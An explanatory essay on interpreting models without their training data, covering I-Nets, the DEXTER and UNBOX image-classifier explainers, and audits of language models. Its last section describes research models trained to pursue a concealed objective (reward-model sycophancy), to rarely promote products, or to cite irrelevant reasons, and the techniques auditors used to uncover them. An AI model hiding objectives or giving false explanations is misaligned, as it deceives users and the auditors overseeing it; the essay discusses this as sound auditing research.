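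*Explanations for Neural Networks by Neural Networks* (Marton, Lüdtke and Bartelt, 2022) introduced *Interpretation Nets*, or I-Nets, which learn from examples to produce a short description. The method has three steps.

1. **Invent many learning tasks**, each with its own artificial dataset.
2. **Train a small network on each task** and keep its weights.
3. **Train a second network, the I-Net,** to take a list of weights as input and return the numbers that define a readable function.

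Nobody has to write model explanations for the I-Net to copy, because its loss only measures how well each function imitates the network it describes:

Loss = average over training networks *f* of [average over inputs *x* of the distance between *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*)],

where *g* is the function that the I-Net returns for the weights of *f*.

The inputs *x* are used only to compute the loss during the I-Net's training, when the researchers have plenty of them because they created the datasets. After training, no loss is computed, so *x* is no longer needed. The explainer enters the weights of the lender's network, and the I-Net returns a function without querying that network.

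The first I-Nets returned polynomials. For each term, the I-Net gave a coefficient and the term's position in a numbered list of all possible terms. The list has 286 terms for ten variables and a total degree of up to three. To train one I-Net, the researchers drew random polynomials, calculated their values at uniformly distributed inputs and trained 45,000 networks on those values.

The main aim at this stage was speed. An I-Net produced a formula in about 0.003 seconds, while symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the network's answers to queries, took about 160 seconds. Symbolic regression was more accurate with five and ten variables, and the gap narrowed with fifteen. The I-Net's errors also varied more, and for some networks its polynomial was badly wrong. All the test networks had learned random polynomials from uniform inputs, so these experiments did not cover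 data with an unfamiliar distribution.

### From polynomials to trees

In their 2024 paper, Marton and colleagues changed the output, the loss and the invented tasks.

The output is now a tree with three levels, which has seven questions and eight leaves. For each question, the I-Net returns a probability and a threshold for every feature. The question uses the feature with the highest probability and its threshold. Suppose the features are income divided by €10,000 and missed payments divided by 12. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 and their thresholds are 0.35 and 0.15, the question is whether the rescaled missed payments are below 0.15, which means fewer than 1.8 missed payments, so at most one. Each feature gets its own threshold because a sensible cut-off for one may make no sense for another.

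Each leaf holds the probability of one of the two answers. A tree for the credit-card network therefore takes 7 × 23 probabilities, 7 × 23 thresholds and 8 leaf values, or 330 numbers. A soft tree takes 184 numbers, 168 for the weights and biases in its questions and two for each leaf.

For yes-or-no answers, the loss for one network is

−average over *x* of [*f*(*x*) log *g*(*x*) + (1 − *f*(*x*)) log(1 − *g*(*x*))],

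where *f*(*x*) is the network's answer, rounded to 0 or 1, and *g*(*x*) is the tree's probability of a 1. When the network answers 1, a tree that gives this answer a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.2 adds 1.61.

The tasks come from the same program as the mixed queries for the credit-card network, which draws from uniform, normal, gamma, beta and Poisson distributions. In a task with 5,000 cases, the program might draw the first 3,000 values of a feature under one random setting and the other 2,000 under another. The first 2,500 cases get the answer 0 and the rest get 1, so this feature partly separates the two classes. Marton and colleagues discarded tasks that a single flat boundary could solve. According to their preprint, they trained each I-Net on 9,000 networks.

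The loss also changed from comparing function and network on uniform inputs, as in the polynomial I-Nets, to comparing them on the data each network was trained on. The new I-Nets therefore learn to maximise fidelity under P for each artificial network, although they receive only its weights.

### Results on real data

The table shows percentage fidelity on real records for the eight datasets from the earlier tests. "Best queries" is the highest average among mixed, uniform and normal queries, and "constant" is the score for always giving the network's more common answer.

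| Dataset (features) | Constant | Ordinary tree, I-Net | Ordinary tree, best queries | Soft tree, I-Net | Soft tree, best queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers (9) | 60.67 | 95.51 | 86.29 | 95.51 | 92.81 |
| Medical insurance (9) | about 53 | 82.71 | 90.75 | 77.44 | 91.20 |
| Breast cancer, original (9) | 68.12 | 97.10 | 83.62 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Breast cancer, diagnostic (10) | 71.43 | 80.36 | 56.43 | 94.64 | 97.50 |
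| Heart disease (13) | 60.00 | 73.33 | 85.67 | 100.00 | 99.33 |
| Cervical cancer (15) | 84.71 | 84.71 | 71.88 | 85.88 | 58.35 |
| Housing loans (16) | 86.89 | 100.00 | 96.89 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Credit-card default (23) | 74.73 | 75.80 | 74.76 | 83.30 | 75.40 |
| **Mean** | about 70 | 86.19 | 80.79 | 92.10 | 89.32 |

The I-Net has the higher mean for both kinds of tree, even though the "best queries" columns give the other methods an advantage. Those columns use the best sampling rule for each dataset, which someone without the training records could not identify. With one rule for all eight datasets, the best means from queries were 73.20 for ordinary trees and 82.82 for soft trees.

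Marton and colleagues count the I-Net as best in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including ties. It loses on medical insurance with both kinds of tree, on heart disease with ordinary trees and on diagnostic breast cancer with soft trees. The preprint counts only statistically significant wins and reports five out of eight for ordinary trees and three out of eight for soft trees. Both papers report a standard deviation of zero for the I-Net because it always returns the same tree for the same weights. The results might still change if the researchers retrained the I-Net or the network it explains.

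Two of the wins for ordinary trees are weak. On cervical cancer, the I-Net scores exactly the same as the constant prediction, so its tree may give every patient the same answer.

On the credit card data, the tree beats the constant by about one percentage point, or 32 clients in a test set of 3,000. It predicts "default" if the client's latest payment was at least three months late and "no default" otherwise. Its other splits change the probabilities but not the predicted class. The rule is sensible, since about 71 per cent of the clients it flags did default. But it flags at most about 3 per cent of clients, judging by the published default rates for each branch, whereas the network predicts default for about 25 per cent. The tree scores 0.04 on Burger's measure of skill, with the constant as the reference.

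This is still much better than the failed tree from mixed queries. A reader of the I-Net's tree would learn one thing that the network probably responds to, but not the reason for most of its default predictions. The soft tree has a skill of 0.34, so the weights evidently allow a better description than the ordinary tree gives, though a much less readable one.

### How much depends on the invented tasks

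To test the new tasks, Marton and colleagues also trained I-Nets on tasks made by the older method. That method draws random functions of the kind the I-Net will return, here trees, and uses them to label uniform inputs. With the older tasks, mean fidelity fell from 86.19 to 50.66 per cent for ordinary trees and from 92.10 to 86.40 per cent for soft trees.

The individual scores suggest that the ordinary trees gave every case the same answer on seven of the eight datasets. On each of the seven, the score equals either the constant's score or 100 minus it. On four of them, including both breast-cancer datasets, that answer would have been the less common one. The older tasks did better in one case, soft trees for medical insurance, with 92.48 per cent compared with 77.44.

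The comparison shows that an I-Net can fail almost completely if its designers choose unsuitable tasks. They could detect this failure only because they had real records to test the I-Net on. The two methods differ in both the inputs and how they label them, so the comparison does not show which change mattered more.

### What the weights reveal about the data

Both I-Net papers argue that the weights "implicitly contain all relevant information about the network function". This is true, since anyone with the weights can calculate the network's output for any input. But a short tree has to leave out part of the function, and the best part to leave out depends on the data distribution, which the function doesn't include. An I-Net would return the same tree for the debt buyer and the bank with a copy of its network, although their clients are very different.

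The weights contain some traces of the training data. In ordinary training, each record changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of the feature that the weight multiplies. If a feature is zero in every record, its weights keep their random starting values, and someone who knew those values could tell that the feature had never varied.

Such traces do not determine the distribution. In the equation that Haim and colleagues used to recover training images, the weights depend only on the examples closest to the decision boundary. Suppose a lender's network refuses 30 per cent of the applicants in its training data, and the lender then adds enough safe applicants, all far from the boundary, to lower that share to 3 per cent. In the idealised case that the equation describes, the same weights still satisfy it, so no method that uses only the weights could tell the two datasets apart.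 Yet a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 70 per cent on the first dataset and 97 per cent on the second.

An I-Net therefore has to guess, and its training determines how. For a given set of weights, the lowest average loss comes from

the tree *g* with the smallest average loss over the artificial tasks that produce weights like these.

The I-Net's prediction can be good if real datasets resemble the artificial ones. In Marton and colleagues' example with two features, the I-Net's tree reached 99.8 per cent fidelity, compared with at most 36.2 per cent for trees fitted to queries. The test favoured the I-Net because the data came from the same program as its training tasks.

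Real records can differ from those tasks. The credit-card data, for example, include six monthly bills, which tend to be similar for the same client. The program draws each feature separately, so it will rarely produce six features that are correlated like this. Marton and colleagues also rebalanced the training records when fewer than a quarter belonged to the rarer class, as in the credit-card default and cervical cancer datasets. Any traces in those networks' weights therefore come from the rebalanced records, while the fidelity scores are for records that were not rebalanced.

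Some evidence suggests that the I-Net picks up useful traces. Its mean fidelity is 13 points higher than that of mixed queries for ordinary trees and 16 points higher for soft trees, although both methods use the same five families of distributions. But each set of mixed queries comes from a single random draw of distributions, whereas the I-Net learned from 9,000 tasks. A fairer comparison would pool queries from thousands of draws before fitting the tree. If the I-Net still did better, the advantage would be more likely to come from the weights.

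### Networks of a different size or order

An I-Net takes a network's weights and constants as a list of fixed length. A network with one layer of 128 hidden units and a single output has 3,201 of them with 23 input features but only 1,409 with nine. The eight datasets have six different numbers of features, so each kind of tree needs six I-Nets. A second hidden layer would also change the list's length and require another I-Net, trained on thousands of new networks.

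The evaluation tested the I-Nets only on networks with the same design and training settings as the ones they learned from, and a lender's network would probably differ. The lender might have used a different training algorithm or stopped training earlier, and either choice could change the patterns in the weights even if the network's answers stayed much the same. An explainer who knows the lender's settings could train a new I-Net on networks that share them, but those settings may be as secret as the data.

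The method is also limited to small models, because nobody could train thousands of large language models to explain one. For large models, researchers have instead tried to interpret the changes that further training makes to the weights.

A subtler problem is that different lists of weights can describe the same network. The two-unit loan network has one unit for missed payments and one for income. Listing the weights for income and then missed payments in each unit, followed by the two constants, gives

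0, 2, −1, 0, −2, 2.5.

If the units swap places, the list becomes

−1, 0, 0, 2, 2.5, −2,

although every applicant gets the same score as before. With 128 units there are about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders. ReLU units add further variety, because doubling all the numbers that feed into a unit and halving the weight on its output also changes nothing.

Marton and colleagues flatten the weights into a single list, so their I-Net has to learn from examples that lists differing only in the order of the units are equivalent. They list a better representation of the weights as future work. One option is to sort the units into a standard order first. Another is to use a design whose output does not depend on the order. Researchers have developed such designs for other tasks that take weights as input. Either option should let an I-Net learn more from the same number of training networks, but the data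 distribution would still be missing.

### Checking the predicted tree

An I-Net always returns a tree, whether or not it is a good one. Researchers can measure its average fidelity on new artificial networks in advance, but this average is weak evidence of its fidelity on one particular network. The polynomial I-Nets failed badly on some networks even though those networks came from the same kind of task as the training networks.

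An explainer that has the weights can also query the network and compare its answers with the tree's. As with any surrogate, this comparison measures fidelity only on the distribution the queries come from.

The explainer can test an I-Net without any data by shuffling the network's hidden units, entering the reordered weights and seeing whether the I-Net returns the same tree. If the tree changes, at least part of the explanation depends on the arbitrary order of the units and not on what the network computes. Neither I-Net paper reports this test. Even if the I-Net passes, only someone with the records could check whether the tree fits real cases.

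## Explaining image classifiers with generated pictures

I-Nets are impractical for image classifiers with millions of weights, but someone explaining such a classifier can use public programs that generate realistic pictures from written descriptions. These programs supply general knowledge of what pictures look like, much as a language model can supply a plausible table of loan applicants.

### Why random pixels tell so little

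A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers. A uniform query sets each number independently at random, so it looks like television static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. A grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels can be divided into 512 side-by-side pairs. In a random picture, the two pixels in a given pair have a 19 per cent chance of differing by less than a tenth of the brightness range, so all 512 pairs do so about once in 10³⁶⁹ queries.

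In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) trained student networks on a teacher classifier's answers to such static and to other pictures unrelated to its task, then tested the students on real images. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent. For the "balanced" rows, they selected pictures so that the teacher gave each answer about equally often.

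| Pictures used as queries | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 81.6 | 33.5 | 14.4 | 2.1 |
| Random noise, balanced | 92.9 | 70.2 | 31.3 | 5.4 |
| House numbers | 97.8 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 17.6 |
| House numbers and other photographs, balanced | 98.8 | 81.6 | 64.9 | 45.2 |

Guessing would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100, so the answers to plain noise contain very little information about those two classifiers. Balancing helps because the teacher puts most noise in a few classes, which leaves the student with few examples of the others. Noise is still of some use. When the researchers also trained on altered copies of each picture, students given balanced noise reached 67.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, though only 18.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. Students given balanced photographs reached 79.2 and 67.2 per cent, close to the 81.8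 and 69.7 per cent reached with the real training images.

A student network can learn something from static, but a person can't, because when a classifier labels static "dog sled", nobody can say in ordinary words what caused the label. An explanation people can use has to mention things like snow, dogs and sleds, so the queries have to contain them.

### Searching over words

Activation maximisation normally changes the pixels directly, often with a penalty for rough or extreme ones, as *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes. A text-to-image generator is a much stronger constraint. One widely used generator, Stable Diffusion, learned from billions of captioned pictures, according to *RoentGen* (2022). The search can then change a description instead of the pixels:

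Best description = the *t* that maximises *f*꜀(*G*(*t*)),

where *G*(*t*) is the picture that the generator draws from the text *t*, and *f*꜀ is the classifier's probability for class *c*. Nearly every query is now a picture of something, and the search also produces words that a person can read.

There are still too many descriptions to try them all. Six words from a vocabulary of 30,522 allow about 8 × 10²⁶ combinations. The program therefore needs a way to tell which word changes would help.

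### DEXTER and the dog sled

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) uses the classifier's weights to guide the search. For the class "dog sled", each round has four steps.

1. **Fill in the blank.** The program gives the sentence "a picture of a ___" to BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words. In front of the sentence it places 768 adjustable numbers, which influence BERT's choice. A longer version of the sentence has six blanks.
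2. **Draw the picture.** If BERT chooses "flower", Stable Diffusion draws a flower.
3. **Classify it.** The classifier gives "dog sled" a probability *p*, and the loss is −log *p*, which falls as *p* rises.
4. **Adjust the numbers.** The program calculates how each of the 768 numbers affected the loss, working back through the classifier, the generator and BERT, and changes them slightly. The three models themselves stay the same.

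BERT chooses among separate words, so a slight change in the numbers usually doesn't change its choice. DEXTER therefore uses a standard approximation that treats the choice as gradual when calculating slopes.

In early experiments, the signal was too weak by the time it had passed back through all three models. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a shortcut. For each blank, the program remembers a *target word*, the one that has given the lowest loss so far, and adds a second loss:

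−log(BERT's probability for the target word).

This loss depends only on BERT, so its signal has a shorter path. A new word replaces the current target only if its loss, averaged over all its appearances, is lower than the loss recorded for the target. Once a word has come up several times, this averaging reduces the influence of a single lucky picture. For dog sleds, the target might move from "flower" to "dog" and then to "sledge". In a published run for the class "patio", the targets included "head", "book", "tree", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" before the search reached "patio".

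To write a report, DEXTER keeps the generated pictures that the classifier assigns to the class. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini describes each picture in a sentence, and a second copy of the same model summarises the descriptions and must state whether the class is biased. The main details in the dog-sled report were snowy landscapes, contact between people and animals, and particular dog breeds.

Two papers provide independent evidence for this report. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) introduced a way to label what a classifier's internal units, or features, respond to. Researchers took the five most important features for a class, marked the regions of real photographs that activated them, and asked online workers whether each feature responded to the object itself (*core*) or to something incidental (*spurious*). *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 ImageNet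 classes and found that 630 of the 5,000 features were spurious. All five features were spurious in 15 classes, including dog sled, where none of the five includes a sled.

### Does the search beat typing the class name?

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on those 15 classes and on 15 others whose five features were all core. For each class they generated 100 pictures from the final description and counted how many the classifier recognised. The table gives the average count.

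| Source of the description | Spurious-feature classes | Core-feature classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
| ChatGPT's description of the class | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

DiffExplainer, an earlier method, adjusts the numerical form of the generator's instructions and doesn't produce readable words. On the classes with core features, DEXTER scored only about a point and a half higher than using the class name, so anyone who knows the name could get nearly the same result without the search.

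The 20-point gain on the other classes is more interesting, but less certain than it looks. Counts varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of 31 points for DEXTER and 39 for the class name, and with only 15 classes in each group, a few can shift the average a lot. The name alone scored 0 for balance beams, howler monkeys and hockey pucks, and 6 for space bars. The generator may have caused some of these failures. For example, "A picture of a puck" does not mention ice hockey, so the generator may draw something else.

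For dog sleds, the name alone already worked in 98 of 100 pictures. The search could hardly improve on that, so any benefit for this class has to come from the report.

The target words were essential. Without them, six-word descriptions averaged 11.83 across the 30 classes. Single words averaged 23.73 without target words and 43.93 with them, still well below the class name's average.

In a separate user study, 100 paid online workers compared generated pictures with real photographs on which a heat map marked the region that activated one of the classifier's units. They chose the kind of similarity they saw, or "none". They more often reported a similarity in meaning or context for DEXTER's pictures, and in shape, colour or texture for DiffExplainer's, and they chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The difference in answers was statistically significant (*p* = 0.032). This suggests that DEXTER's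 pictures are easier to connect to the marked regions, but someone can see a resemblance to snow without knowing whether snow made the classifier answer "dog sled".

### Checking for invented details

A language model writing a report may add details from its general knowledge. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this by adding the main details from each report to the class name and generating another 100 pictures. The average count rose from 64.73 to 81.06, a gain of 16.33 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.43 to 25.24).

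Nine of the 30 classes already scored 100 with the name alone, so they could not improve. All but one of the other 21 did. The exception was the rifle, where adding people in dark clothing and sunglasses lowered the score from 85 to 68. Carnemolla and colleagues regard this as the one clear case of an invented detail.

Extra words might also help by telling the generator what to draw. Adding "ice hockey" to "puck", for example, removes an ambiguity, whatever the classifier relies on. Length alone does not explain the gain, since ChatGPT's longer descriptions did slightly worse than the names alone. A stricter control would add equally specific details that the report did not mention.

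### Reports on two age classifiers

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether DEXTER could find a bias they had planted. They trained two networks to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One learned from a balanced set of faces, and the other from a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER generated 50 pictures per age group for each network and wrote four reports.

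All four verdicts were right: the reports described both age groups as biased for the skewed network and neither as biased for the balanced one. The reasons were less convincing. The report on younger people first named biases in skin tone and facial features, neither of which the researchers had planted, and then mentioned a "slight focus" on male subjects. A reader who did not know which bias had been planted could easily have investigated skin tone first.

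The online workers gave the reports an average of 4.01 out of 5, but they knew from the question which bias the training data did or didn't contain. They could recognise the right passage in a report without having to decide which of the suspected biases were real. Four reports are also too few to estimate how often DEXTER would miss a bias or report one that isn't there.

Carnemolla and colleagues also wrote reports from the training images in the same way and compared the texts. The average similarity was high, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. However, the same language model wrote every report from the same outline, so even reports with opposite conclusions might score highly. The study does not include scores for such reports.

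### UNBOX and the dog sled

DEXTER needs the classifier's weights, which companies that offer a model only through an online service do not release. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the calculated slopes with suggestions from language models. It receives only the classifier's probability for the chosen class and does not need the class's name.

The search begins with "a picture of a random object". Suppose it has reached "a dog running across a field", and the moving average of recent probabilities for "dog sled" is 0.001. The next description, "a husky running through snow", scores 0.004. The program computes two numbers:

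Trend = latest probability − moving average = 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003,

Distance = max(0, 0.01 − latest probability) = 0.006.

A trend above 0.0001 counts as an improvement, and the distance determines how large the next change should be. The program looks up a written instruction for that combination of trend and distance, for example that the description is on the right track but needs moderate changes. One language-model agent reads the instruction and suggests an edit, such as adding a sled. A second agent rewrites the description in at most 20 words, and the generator draws the next picture.

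Language models can repeat themselves, so the program shows the first agent its last ten attempts and suggestions. It also keeps a longer-term list of useful words. When a description scores at least 0.01, the program generates a picture from each of its meaningful words alone and saves the five words whose pictures get the highest probabilities. For dog sleds, "huskies", "snow" and "sled" might each raise the probability. Without the list, the search might settle on one of them and drop the others.

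A probability of 0.01 is a low threshold, since the classifier still assigns 99 per cent to the other classes, but it is ten times what each of 1,000 classes would get if all were equally likely. Such a low threshold also requires the classifier's owner to report probabilities precisely. If an online service rounded them to whole per cents, 0.001 and 0.004 would both appear as zero, and the agents would learn nothing from the change.

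The search stops when the classifier recognises ten pictures in a row or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end H100 processors, so one class can take more than four hours, and all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take up to 174 days. DEXTER needs about ten minutes per class on three such processors, or a week for all of them. However, UNBOX's thousand pictures and single-word tests amount to far fewer queries than the tens of millions in even the smaller of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs.

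### Scores for the recovered words

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on the same 30 classes with two classifiers: ResNet50, an older design that builds up from small patches of a picture, and ViT, a vision transformer that compares patches across the whole picture. The *identification* score measured whether the five recovered words were closest in meaning to the right class name. The *visual grounding* score measured how well the results of searching real ImageNet photographs with those words matched photographs of the right class.

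| Method | What it uses | Identification, ResNet50 | Identification, ViT | Grounding, ResNet50 | Grounding, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | Nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

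Random words score about one in 30, the same as guessing among 30 classes. If the identification score is the share of classes identified, UNBOX found about 19 of the 30 for ResNet50 and 15 for ViT. That is a good result for a method that starts from "a random object" and receives one number per picture. Its lead over WWW on ResNet50 means little, because UNBOX's score varied by 0.09 between runs. UNBOX scored lower than WWW on grounding for both classifiers, although WWW had the advantage of using the test photographs to find its words. The true class names scored 0.90.

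Surprisingly, UNBOX beat DEXTER in all four columns with less access. But UNBOX also uses a newer generator and a newer language model, so the comparison does not show that written advice works better than gradients.

A low identification score can mean that the search failed or that the classifier relies on something other than the named object. UNBOX found that ViT's "space bar" class responds to general scenes of typing, whether or not the key is visible. Words about typing describe the classifier correctly but are further from the name "space bar", so they score lower. Carnemolla and colleagues reasonably defend the low scores on this basis, but it also means that someone without real images could not tell a bad search from a biased classifier by comparing the words with the class name.

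To find out which parts of UNBOX matter, the researchers tested reduced versions on ten classes. Without the long memory or the distance signal, identification was 0.50 and grounding 0.42. Adding the distance signal left identification at 0.50 and lowered grounding to 0.40. Adding the memory as well raised them to 0.90 and 0.87. The memory therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, although the researchers didn't test it without the distance signal. The ten classes must have been easier than average, since the full method scored much lower on all 30.

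UNBOX works badly when words cannot describe what the classifier responds to. Its search for "howler monkey" kept changing direction without settling. Many of the training photographs show dense foliage with subtle textures that no short description can reproduce.

### How the generator shapes the explanation

A generator trained on captioned photographs learns which things appear together. If asked for a dog sled, it will probably add huskies and snow, because most pictures of dog sleds contain them. The captions of the generated pictures and the report then mention huskies and snow, even if the classifier responds only to the sled. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) similarly criticizes TEXTER, another method that turns generated images into text, because the images may contain elements that played no direct part in the classifier's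 decision.

DEXTER's rule of keeping only pictures that the classifier recognises does not solve this. The classifier recognised 98 of the 100 pictures made from the name "dogsled", so the rule would remove just two. A report on the rest would mostly describe how Stable Diffusion draws dog sleds.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues tested whether the starting word influences the search by using a misleading one, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average count was 76.8, compared with 75.4 for the usual start. The search can therefore recover from a bad starting word. But both searches used the same generator, so the test could not reveal associations that the generator adds to every picture.

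Changing one thing at a time would be a better test. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an agent that does this. It might hypothesise that a classifier recognises teachers by their classrooms, then generate pictures of teachers with and without classrooms. If the classifier's scores for the two sets differ too little, the agent revises the hypothesis and tries again. To test the agent, the researchers built 130 models with known dependencies by lowering an object detector's score whenever a chosen attribute was missing. The agent's findings improved with repeated rounds of checking.

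Their agent also searches a fixed set of images for those that score highest, so the method does use data. The comparison itself needs only a generator. For the dog-sled class, an explainer could generate huskies in snow without a sled, and a sled on grass pulled by poodles. If the first set scored high and the second low, the classifier would be relying on the surroundings. The explainer would have to check the pictures first, because the generator might put snow on the grass or leave out the poodles.

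### Sufficient causes and common ones

Even a perfectly controlled test shows only that some kind of picture is enough to get an answer, not how often the classifier receives such pictures. For "space bar", DEXTER's report listed grids of framed artworks and black-and-white images. Adding these features to the class name made the classifier recognise more pictures, perhaps because a grid of frames looks like a keyboard. Few people would send such a picture to a classifier, so these features may explain almost none of the "space bar" answers it gives in practice.

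DEXTER and UNBOX would give two users of a classifier the same explanation even if its answers were wrong far more often for one than for the other. Suppose a classifier answers "dog sled" for 95 per cent of pictures with a sled and for 90 per cent of pictures with huskies in snow but no sled. A sled-racing club uses it on a collection in which 20 per cent of pictures show sleds and 1 per cent show huskies in snow without one. About 5 per cent of its "dog sled" answers are then mistakes about huskies. On a website for dog owners, where 1 per cent of pictures show sleds and 10 per cent show huskies in snow without one, about 90 per cent of its "dog sled" answers are such mistakes.

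The generator cannot supply the missing frequencies, because its pictures reflect the captioned photographs it learned from and the words in the prompt, and the search favours whichever pictures produce the strongest response. An explainer can report that huskies in snow are often sufficient for the answer "dog sled", but calling them the usual reason for that answer requires knowing what pictures the user has.

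### Retraining with the discovered words

Both teams also used the words they found to correct biased classifiers. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier can do well on average by relying on the background, but it fails on birds shown against the opposite background. DEXTER found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds.

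The researchers then used CLIP, an image-text model, to compare these words with the dataset's pictures. They sorted the pictures by bird and background, and retrained a classifier with emphasis on the group where it did worst. The table gives the percentage accuracy in that group. The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people in the dataset are men.

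| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No groups, ordinary training | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Words from UNBOX | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Words from DEXTER | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| True group labels | 89.9 | 90.0 |

Sorting real pictures by these words was therefore almost as useful as sorting them by the true labels. The search for words used no data, but sorting and retraining used the dataset's images and class labels, which an outside explainer does not have. UNBOX also started with more help than in the 30-class tests, since on Waterbirds its search began with "a picture of a bird". Both datasets are standard tests with well-known biases, so success on them is weaker evidence that UNBOX can find a bias nobody suspects.

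### Medical scans and other specialised pictures

No published test of DEXTER or UNBOX uses specialised images such as medical scans, although hospitals have some of the strongest reasons to withhold training data. Both methods need a generator that can produce images like those the classifier normally receives, and general-purpose generators have often failed to do this for medical images.

*Medical diffusion on a budget* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, when asked for an MRI scan of a prostate, produced pictures that vaguely resembled medical scans but were not close to a prostate MRI. Common scans may be easier, since the same paper cites earlier work in which a request for a lung X-ray gave pictures somewhat like real ones. *Expanding Small-Scale Datasets with Guided Imagination* (2022) found that Stable Diffusion could not make realistic pictures of colon tissue even when it started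 from real ones, and that another generator, DALL-E 2, had the same problem.

Using such pictures would again mean querying the classifier far from its training data. Its predictions could be as arbitrary as those for random pixels, and people would be more likely to trust them because the pictures look vaguely medical. A radiologist should therefore look at the generated scans before anyone interprets the classifier's predictions on them.

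Further training can fix the generator. *RoentGen* adapted Stable Diffusion to chest X-rays and produced varied, high-quality images. *Pixels Under Pressure* (2025) found that this works only if the training changes the part of the generator that forms the image. Adapting only the part that processes the text, or only the part that compresses the image, gave unrealistic results. These studies used versions of Stable Diffusion, and newer generators may produce better medical images without further training.

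Adapting a generator requires real scans, but they do not have to be the ones used to train the classifier. A public collection from other hospitals could be enough to teach a generator what a chest X-ray looks like. That collection might still lack something particular to the original hospital, such as a label that its machines print in the corner of every scan. If the classifier had learned to rely on that label, a search that never produced an image with one would not reveal this.

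## Language models whose training text is withheld

An auditor can easily get realistic queries for a language model by taking prompts from public text or having the model write them, so there is no need to use random noise. But the model may behave normally on almost every prompt and differently on a few. The training text would help the auditor find those few, but developers often withhold it.

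### Behaviour that shows only on some prompts

Suppose a model promotes one company's products in its answers to one ordinary prompt in 10,000. An auditor who sends 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing this. As with the rare drug interaction, a report that the model never promotes the products would still have a fidelity of 99.99 per cent under P, so checking it on a sample of real prompts probably won't expose the mistake. If the auditor had the training text, they might find the mistake by searching for the examples that taught the model to promote the products.

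Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested a milder version of the problem. They *fine-tuned* 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, by training each one further on a narrow set of examples. Each copy learned to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden decision tree that used one to four of ten listed facts. A second language model saw ten random inputs with the copy's answers and guessed the rule, and a third applied the guess to other inputs. The table gives the percentage of answers the third model predicted correctly for copies that had not learned to explain their decisions. In the last column, the guesser also saw how much each fact contributed to each answer, calculated from the copy's weights.

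| Facts used by the tree | Ten queries only | Ten queries and contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 |

Each tree gave its more common answer between 50 and 60 per cent of the time, so with four facts, predictions based on the queries were little more accurate than always guessing that answer. A tree of that size has 16 leaves, so ten queries leave at least six untested. The queries came from the same distribution as the test inputs, so the problem was that there were too few of them, not that they were unrealistic, as with the credit-card tree.

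A language model can also generate explanations of its answers, which a loan network cannot. When Zhong and colleagues trained the copies to give their true reasons, prompting for a reason raised accuracy from 73.0 to 81.8 per cent. When they trained the copies to cite irrelevant facts, the same prompt lowered accuracy from 75.0 to 73.1 per cent. An auditor who cannot tell which kind of model this is does not know whether to use its explanations.

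### The hidden-objective audit

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find a planted objective without knowing what to look for. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, call the objective reward-model sycophancy. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. A model with this objective gives whatever answer the reward model would score highest, even if another would serve the user better. Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal the objective.

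Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One successful technique was to inspect the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that splits a model's internal activity into features that a person may be able to name. Marks and colleagues also used two techniques that don't require access to the model's internals. One makes the model write the user's next message, and the other gives it text to continue outside the conversation format. Either may reveal things the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

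The three successes and one failure are too few results to show how much access to the training text helps. Teams differ in skill and method, and an auditor with the training text may also have the weights, so any of these could explain a difference in success. A clean test would give many similar teams the same tools and withhold the training text from a random half. This would be expensive because each team can take part only once before it knows the answer.

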